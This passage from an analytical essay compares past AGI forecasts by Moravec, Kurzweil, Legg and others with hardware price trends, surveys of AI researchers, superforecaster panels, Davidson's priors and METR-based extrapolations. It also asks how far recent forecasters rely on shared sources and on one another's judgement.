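With 8-bit numbers the result is twice as high, about 1.8 × 10^14. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but neural networks often work well enough with them. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers and notes that AI training typically runs at lower precision and therefore faster.

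Epoch AI found that the amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Extending that trend in both directions gives a date of hardware parity for each estimate of the brain's computing power.

| Brain-compute estimate | Operations per second | Parity forecast for $1,000 | Parity on the current trend, 16-bit | Parity on the current trend, 8-bit |
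|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | By 2030 | About 2020 | About 2018 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | The 2020s | 2026 | About 2024 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^15 | – | 2031 | 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 2020 or 2025 | 2039 | 2037 |

Moravec's hardware forecast has come true, or very nearly so. Kurzweil's will probably be more than a decade late. (He was thinking of 1999 dollars, and $1,000 then was worth nearly $2,000 now, but this brings his date forward by less than two years.)

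Kurzweil's mistake was mainly in the doubling time. He assumed that the computing $1,000 buys would double every 12 months, but between the late 1990s and the end of 2025 it doubled every 16 to 21 months, depending on whether we start from his ordinary PC or his neural chips and whether we correct for inflation. Moravec had also seen 12-month doubling in the late 1990s, but his lower estimate of the brain's computing power left much more room for a slowdown. Legg's guess in 2010 that computers would double in speed every 21 months was about right.

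The recent figures also show that extending a few years of data can make a forecast badly wrong. Epoch AI found that computing per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, a rate at which it would double in about twelve years. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation of chips.

These comparisons make the forecasts look slightly more accurate than they are. Epoch AI uses each chip's peak speed and leaves out the price of the rest of the computer. An Nvidia H100 chip cost about $26,000 in 2025, and nobody can buy just $1,000 worth of one. Moravec also thought a machine equal to the brain would need 100 million megabytes of memory, and a $1,000 computer has well under a thousandth of that.

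### Does hardware set the pace?

The most powerful computers have already passed all of these estimates. Japan's Earth Simulator passed the *Mind Children* figure in 2002. In 2020 another Japanese supercomputer, Fugaku, could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s by Carlsmith's figures, which is 4,000 times Moravec's later estimate for the brain and twenty times Kurzweil's. Neither machine produced human-level AI, so a computer as powerful as a brain is clearly not enough to produce it.

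In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that we should have expected this. In his account, the computing power people have rises over time, while the computing power they would need to build an AGI falls as they learn more about how to do it. AGI becomes possible when the two meet. The brain is one evolved design, so we can infer little from the computing it uses about how much an AGI would need now or how fast that amount is falling.

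Yudkowsky tests the argument by replacing computing power with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and computers use energy very differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power seems reasonable only because we understand so little about computation. He adds that if a brain's worth of hardware were nearly enough for AGI, the supercomputers of the day should already have matched the vision and agility of a spider.

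The energy comparison is a little unfair, since more computing power has made AI programs better in many fields and a larger electricity supply alone would not have. But Yudkowsky is right that knowing the brain's computing power isn't enough to predict when AGI will arrive. A forecaster also has to know how much computing power people will need to build it with the methods they have at the time.

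Some readers thought Yudkowsky had picked the wrong target. In the comments, he suggested that Moravec may have changed his argument between 1988 and 1998, after another ten years had made his earlier prediction look less likely. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called this uncharitable and probably a misreading. The passage in *Mind Children* gives dates for hardware, and Christiano took the book to expect large effects from AI between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. The texts support Christiano on what Moravec predicted. But Moravec did write that intelligence would not lag far behind hardware, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to that claim whatever the date.

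In the same discussion, Shulman defended the premise by citing experiments that run old and new software on old and new computers. In Christiano's chess example, winning the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship with modern algorithms would have taken about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computing, and winning it with modern hardware would have taken less than a thousandth. By that measure, hardware improved far more than software.

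The comparison reverses if we ask what it takes to match the programs of 2015, because the old algorithms hardly improve however much computing they get. Vanessa Kosoy, who does mathematical research on AI safety, asked whether anyone really believed that the search methods of older chess programs could match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with any reasonable amount of extra hardware. Mark Xu suggested that the two results can be reconciled if each algorithm makes good use of extra computing only up to some point, and a new one is valuable mainly because it can keep improving beyond that point.

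If Xu is right, hardware sets the pace of AI progress only while researchers keep finding algorithms that can use it. This is close to Legg's argument about scalable algorithms. It also explains how Fugaku could have more computing power than a brain without being intelligent, since nobody had a program that could turn that much computing into general intelligence.

### Running a mind and training one

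Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how much computing a finished mind needs to run. A modern AI system must first be trained, which takes far more computing. Carlsmith gives the example of the image classifier ResNet-152, which uses about 10^10 operations to classify one image but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

We can make a rough estimate of the training a person gets by assuming that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second for thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds:

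10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, and companies' training runs passed 10^24 within a few years, but AGI didn't arrive then either. $1,000 now buys 9 × 10^13 operations per second, and a machine with that speed would need more than a century to train GPT-3, even running at full speed.

Moravec could hardly have foreseen this in 1988. As Yudkowsky points out, researchers at the time could only train networks a few layers deep, and nobody knew how to get steadily better results by spending more on training. Moravec's 1993 example of vision programs tuned by another program was a small version of the idea, but his estimate left out the computation needed for tuning.

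Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built her 2020 model, known as Bio Anchors, around the computing needed to train a neural network to match the brain. She estimated this from how large the network would have to be and how many examples it would need to learn from. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computing, assuming that hardware would get cheaper and that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. She also considered other starting points, including the computing a brain does in a lifetime and the computing done by all the brains in our evolutionary history.

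Cotra forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Daniel Kokotajlo's comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, she gave a 50% chance that 10^35 operations would be enough for it with the methods of 2020. That is a hundred billion times the rough figure for a human lifetime. Alexander reported in *Biological Anchors* that she put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

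Yudkowsky thought the biological anchors model repeated Moravec's mistake with a different quantity. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions about how people would develop the technology, which the model explicitly didn't make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms people had made but still valued the method for setting limits on the date.

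Those limits depend on the inputs. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Karnofsky discussed Matthew Barnett's criticism that the price of computing was then halving only about every 3.5 years. Cotra's cautious version of the model used that rate, capped hardware improvement and made other pessimistic assumptions, but its weighted average still gave a 50% chance by 2100. Changing the assumptions moved the median date by almost fifty years, so the model is better at setting limits than at choosing a year.

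Yudkowsky doubted that it could even set a late limit, because it assumes that a large enough network of the current kind would work at all. He suspected that a brain-sized GPT model would level off not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at the level he expected of GPT-4. That now looks wrong, although companies have added new training methods as well as making models larger.

Alexander returned to the argument in an essay read on the *Astral Codex Ten Podcast* (2026). He judged that Cotra had been right about scaling and that her assumptions had held up in most cases where contemporaries challenged them. But he no longer found her date in the 2050s plausible, and said current discussion mostly ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that her dates were too late. He was apparently right about the direction, though he had doubted the method that brought the date closer.

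### Who paid for the progress?

The forecasts relied on falling prices, but recent growth in AI computing has come mostly from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, adjusted for inflation. Quarterly spending rose about sixteenfold, while the computing each dollar bought rose 2.5-fold.

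16 × 2.5 = 40 times as much computing power bought per quarter

On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of that increase, and more computing per dollar accounts for the other quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that the world's total AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, nearly three times as fast as the amount of computing a dollar buys.

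Moravec expected AI to arrive only when the machines it needed became cheap, because he thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to it. Companies now spend thousands of times that much on chips every quarter, partly because they can train a system once and then run many copies of it.

Cheap machines matter more for running AI than for training it. Epoch AI reported in its review of 2025 that the best open models a consumer graphics chip can run reach the performance of the leading models within a year. An AGI might therefore run on something like Moravec's personal computer soon after a company trained it in a data centre. His hardware date would then be close to the date when ordinary people could own an AGI, though he chose it for other reasons.

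### If AGI arrives in 2028

If a machine that meets Legg's definition of AGI appeared in 2028, all four dates would look accurate, but a date can be right even when the reasoning behind it is wrong.

If AGI arrived in 2029, Kurzweil's forecast would be the clearest case of a correct date based on wrong assumptions. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020 and to have the power of about a thousand brains by 2029. On the current trend, it will have about a fiftieth of the power of one brain in 2029, using his own estimate of the brain's power. He allowed nine years for software after the hardware was ready, but AGI would arrive about ten years before a $1,000 computer matched the brain. Companies would have made up for the slower fall in the price of computing by buying far more chips. Kurzweil would deserve credit for expecting growth in computing to transform AI, but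 his calculation would not have justified the year.

AGI in 2028 would appear to fit Moravec's reasoning better, because it would come only two years after his cheap hardware arrived around 2026, as short a lag as he expected. But that hardware would have played little part in creating the AGI, and the lag would be 26 years counted from 2002, when the Earth Simulator passed his 1988 figure. He left out the cost of training, which made his date too early, and he didn't foresee how much companies would spend, which made it too late. These errors would roughly have cancelled. AGI in 2028 would also be at least ten years earlier than the dates he gave for humanlike performance.

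Legg's assumptions would rank highest, because progress has followed both his timeline and the reasons he gave for it. Researchers found algorithms that keep improving with more data and computing, and their success attracted investment that paid for more of both. In 2009 he also expected machine learning to become powerful enough within ten years to do the work of the cortex. Deep learning advanced enormously in that decade, though mostly through methods other than the deep belief networks he named.

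Legg's timing would still be partly luck. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than two hundred times what a person hears or reads in a lifetime. If we count words, AI had therefore crossed his threshold by the start of the 2020s. His argument doesn't explain why AGI should take another eight years rather than two or twenty.

Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence by 2030, so an AGI in 2028 would not by itself confirm his prediction. If greater-than-human intelligence followed quickly, that would support his view that machines would soon go beyond human equivalence, but it would be little evidence about whether the early part of his range was ever reasonable.

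The general premise that more computing brings more intelligence would gain more support than any of the dates, and recent evidence already favours it. In 1998, Hanson wondered whether faster computers helped only in fields such as chess and vision. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that scores on different AI tests are well correlated, even across subjects. In December 2025, it had found that progress in AI capabilities had sped up, while spending on chips was rising steeply. These findings fit the premise, though better algorithms and training data could also improve many abilities at once.

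A successful date would be weaker evidence for a forecaster's method than it seems, because we should also count the steps that failed. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose we start with a 20% chance that Kurzweil's method is sound. If it is, AGI has a 30% chance of arriving within a year of his date, compared with 6% for a date chosen at random from fifty years. A sound method would also have a 10% chance of missing the date of hardware parity by more than ten years, compared with 50% for an unsound one.

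odds after both = (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.30 ÷ 0.06) × (0.10 ÷ 0.50) = 0.25

The success raises the chance that the method is sound from 20% to 56%, and the failure brings it back to 20%. We also couldn't count the success again in full for each of the other forecasters, because they all relied on the same premise that would have made them right.

If one copy of the first AGI ran on 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, the estimates of the brain's computing power would have been a fair guide to what a machine needs. If it ran on far less, Yudkowsky would have been right that engineers can produce intelligence that needs less computing power than the evolved brain. The price trend is easier to test, because companies may stop increasing their spending before AGI arrives. The computing power they buy would then grow about 1.5-fold a year, compared with almost fourfold recently. If AI kept improving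 at the same speed, neither cheaper chips nor bigger budgets could have been determining that speed.

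## Do forecasts made in other ways reach the same years?

Forecasts that draw little on Moravec or Kurzweil mostly give later dates. Large surveys of AI researchers, and panels of people with good records of predicting world events, put AGI near the middle of the century. Forecasts of AGI in the late 2020s come mainly from people who extrapolate recent progress in AI. These forecasters don't need an estimate of the brain's computing power, but they use much of the same data and sometimes rely on one another's judgement.

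### The forecasters' contemporaries

Twenty-six contributors to *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (2006), a volume supported by the US National Science Foundation, estimated when various technologies would arrive. Their median date for AI functionally equivalent to the human brain was 2085, more than half a century after Kurzweil's date for the Turing test.

The contributors had a professional interest in futuristic technology, so they were not a particularly sceptical group, but nobody had picked them because they expected AGI. They are therefore a better check on Legg's date than the colleagues he asked, although there were only 26 of them and many presumably worked outside AI.

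In 2010 the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues published an assessment by people who had attended a conference on AGI. The attendees already took the idea seriously, and many probably knew the argument from cheap hardware, so we would expect their forecasts to lean early. They put a large share of the probability on the next few decades, but usually less than Legg did.

### Surveys of AI researchers

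Surveying everyone who publishes in AI reduces this kind of selection. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey first published in 2016. Its respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. High-level machine intelligence here means machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

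Katja Grace and colleagues have since run much larger surveys. In autumn 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The combined answers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

AI Impacts defines the event in these surveys as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers asked other respondents about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Those respondents gave even odds of that happening by 2116.

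The two dates are 69 years apart, three times the spread between Vinge's and Moravec's central dates, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports another odd pair of answers from the same survey. The median respondent gave AI a 25% chance of doing every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

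The analysis adds further uncertainty. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. We should read 2047 as "around the middle of the century", with perhaps a one-in-six chance by 2030.

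The newest round surveyed over 1,000 researchers in December 2024. The median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, 28 years earlier than that, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found. The researchers' AGI forecasts may also be too late, though mathematics may have been unusually easy for AI.

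These surveys draw little on Moravec or Kurzweil. People qualified for them by publishing research, whatever they thought of AGI, and the definitions mention neither brains nor the price of computing. But the respondents all follow the same field. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the even-odds date moved thirteen years earlier. The same news can mislead thousands of people at once, so even 2,778 answers are far from independent.

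### Platforms and panels

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast events and build up a record of accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that Metaculus users' median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, or about 37 years earlier. If users had just kept guessing that AGI was a generation away, the date would have moved six years later.

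A platform like Metaculus has to define AGI by results that people can verify. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the definition narrower and probably the forecast dates earlier. They also warn that certain kinds of technologist may be overrepresented among the users. Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions, but nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI. Its median doesn't show where users got their views. Some have surely read Kurzweil, and others may be following the surveys or one another.

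The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is easier to interpret because its panel has known members. They include AI scientists, economists, other experts, and superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 the institute asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed.

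The institute used a demanding definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It could cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. A machine could be what Legg calls minimal AGI years before it met this standard.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability falling by 2039 and three quarters by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. To include it, we need the year by which the experts' conditional probability reaches:

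0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%

That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the overall even-odds date is roughly 2057. (This treats the medians as if one person had given them all.)

Superforecasters are probably the best outsiders to consult, since they earned their reputation on questions unrelated to AI. In a 2022 tournament, they gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, about 20% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The experts gave 3%, about 45% and 85% for the same years. Sarma and colleagues note that the two groups still disagreed about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion, so the superforecasters were evidently not just deferring to the experts.

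By 2026 the superforecasters' date was slightly earlier than the experts'. They had learned a good deal in the meantime, and their earlier forecasts may have needed correcting. Todd compared forecasts with eighteen months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

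Todd sits on the institute's panel and thought he was more bullish than most. In August 2025 he expected that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

This record makes the superforecasters' 2047 look too late, but it doesn't show by how much. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 had predicted AI's progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still doubt that those scores have much to do with AGI. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, for example, disagree about how much benchmarks mean, and Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away.

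### Priors from research effort

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast AGI without looking at how capable AI had become. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than the human.

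The simplest version treats each year as a trial that might succeed and applies Laplace's rule of succession. After N failures and no successes, the rule gives a chance of (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2) that the next trial also fails. With 64 failed years by the end of 2020, the chance of sixteen more failures is:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%

This leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson rejected this result because the rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the very first year, which nobody should have believed in 1956. He replaced the 50% with a smaller number, based on how often people succeed at comparable things, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. If the chance in the first year is 1/X, and n years have already failed, his preferred version amounts to:

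chance of AGI in the next m years = m ÷ (X − 1 + n + m)

With X = 300, the chance for 2021 to 2036 is 16 ÷ 379, or about 4%. With X = 100, it is about 9%.

Davidson then defined trials by growth in other inputs instead of by years. One version used a given percentage increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and another used an increase in the computing power that went into the largest AI systems. The table gives his estimated chances of AGI by 2036 for low, central and high values of the first-trial probability.

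| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson weighted these versions together, included a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. None of these estimates comes near an even chance in the late 2020s. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, after 70 years without it, the calendar-year formula gives about a 1% chance that it will arrive by the end of 2030.

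The calendar-year version shares nothing with Moravec's calculation and gives the lowest probabilities. Counting growth in computing nearly quadruples the central figure, because Davidson expected computing to grow quickly over the following years. So even in a method designed to ignore the details of AI, including the growth of computing makes the forecast for AGI earlier.

Davidson's result is still weak evidence against AGI arriving in the late 2020s. He meant it as a starting point for people to update with other evidence, and AI has advanced enormously since 2021. Anyone who knew of that progress and still gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030 would be ignoring most of the evidence we have.

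### Extrapolating AI's own progress

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds a stated share of the time, usually 50% or 80%. In April 2026 the longest 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours. In May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

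To turn the trend into a date, forecasters choose a horizon that an AI would need for some milestone and extend the trend until it gets there:

date = start date + doubling time × log2(required horizon ÷ starting horizon)

This is Moravec's formula with task length in place of operations per second. The wait is again proportional to the doubling time, and nobody knows the required horizon, just as nobody knew how much computing a brain does. The table starts from 3.1 hours in April 2026, when Anthropic released the preview, and counts a year as 2,000 working hours.

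| Required horizon, at 80% success | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2028 | 2028 | 2029 |
| One working year | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Three working years | 2029 | 2031 | 2032 |

A forecaster can therefore reach the late 2020s with ordinary assumptions, if one of these horizons is enough. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research thought it was not. He expected the horizon to double every 170 days, so that in about four years AI would succeed at one-month tasks 80% of the time. He then allowed perhaps two more years before AI could automate research engineering, and longer for the rest of AI research. He gave full automation of AI research a 15% chance by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033.

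The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has reached earlier dates with the same measurements. Its members are best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario set in what was then their most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median has since moved both earlier and later, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and its later updates.

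| Stated in | Event | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher would let the company replace its human researchers too. Both are milestones on the way to AGI. The newer forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

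In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and his required horizon from three years to one. In the simple table, those two changes move the date from 2031 to 2029. His published date was earlier still because the group's model also includes AI speeding up AI research. The update called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding, despite its flaws.

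The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

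These forecasts reach the late 2020s without using Moravec's or Kurzweil's estimate of the brain. But the group's model still takes the growth of computing as an input. It converts progress into "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in software. If companies could no longer add computing at the expected rate, the dates would move later, as Moravec's would have. The group can, however, compare computing with what AI does, whereas Moravec had to assume that more computing would lead to more capable AI.

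### How far do today's forecasters lean on one another?

Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing as "independent" methods, and argue that their common shift towards earlier dates strengthens the evidence. The methods differ, but their users have all watched the same AI models improve, so the shift may show only that they all reacted to the same progress. That progress is a good reason to expect AGI sooner, but we can't count it again for each method.

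The dates also get earlier as the forecasters share more material.

| Forecast | Central date or chance | Use of growth in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, calendar years only | 4% by 2036 | None |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | Not in the questions |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | Not in the question |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | About 2033 | Unknown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 2027 | An input to the model |

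One explanation is that people who read the same sources persuade each other to expect early dates. Another is that the people who follow AI most closely know the most about it and end up using the same few good sources. Todd's scores favour the second explanation, at least for short-term progress. The forecasts also concern different events, and the AI Futures Project's milestone should come before the others.

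METR's measurements are the most important shared source. Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project both built forecasts on them, and the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to predict them. METR's tasks come mostly from software, which is easier to test automatically than most work. If success at software is a poor guide to success at other jobs, the forecasts that rely on these tasks will all be too early. Three such forecasts whose errors had a correlation of 0.8 would count as only about 1.15 independent ones.

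The AI Futures Project tried to rely less on METR. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways of dating the automated coder. One extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and the other extrapolates the leading company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently" and became slightly more confident as a result.

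Kokotajlo's three matching answers are weaker evidence than he suggests, because he chose the settings for all three and the methods fed into the same model, with the same assumptions about how computing would grow. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in a note that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the settings. They had tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen results from a simplified model before he set his figures for uplift.

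Although its methods had agreed, the group moved all its dates within three months, because METR's report on Anthropic showed faster progress than any of the group's settings had made likely. Several methods again agree in its November update, giving dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. Two use workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up, and a third extends a graph that Anthropic shared. The group's main model now keeps only simulated futures that match METR's estimate. If Anthropic's progress looks faster than it is, most of these methods will be wrong in the same direction.

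The forecasters also influence one another directly. Kokotajlo credited his move from 2027 to 2028 mainly to an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing, and his move to the end of 2029 followed a conversation with Greenblatt. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt thanked Kokotajlo, Lifland and Ajeya Cotra for comments or discussion. Cotra, Grace, Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman had all commented on Davidson's report. Years before that, Hanson and Shulman had questioned Moravec and Legg about their forecasts. The AI Futures Project's November update uses a newer model of Davidson's as one of its methods.

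Still, these people do disagree with one another. Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance. He also put the chance of a much faster trend in time horizons at 10% or 15%, and thought Kokotajlo would say 35%. Commenting on a friend's draft can expose a mistake as well as spread one, and these disagreements suggest that members of the circle do check each other's reasoning.

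Sam Clarke, who has surveyed people about deference on AI timelines, has urged forecasters to say whom they defer to. Kokotajlo's August forecast shows why this helps. He thought AI was making software engineers twice as fast and would have to make them twenty times as fast before it could replace them. The gain over normal speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times that speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings.

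Kokotajlo took Anthropic's surveys of its staff to suggest that this quantity was doubling about every three and a half months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. He used five months instead, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. In the simple version of the method, that change moves the arrival of an automated coder from November 2027 to about May 2028. Without his note, a reader comparing his forecast with theirs would have mistaken some of his deference to them for independent agreement.
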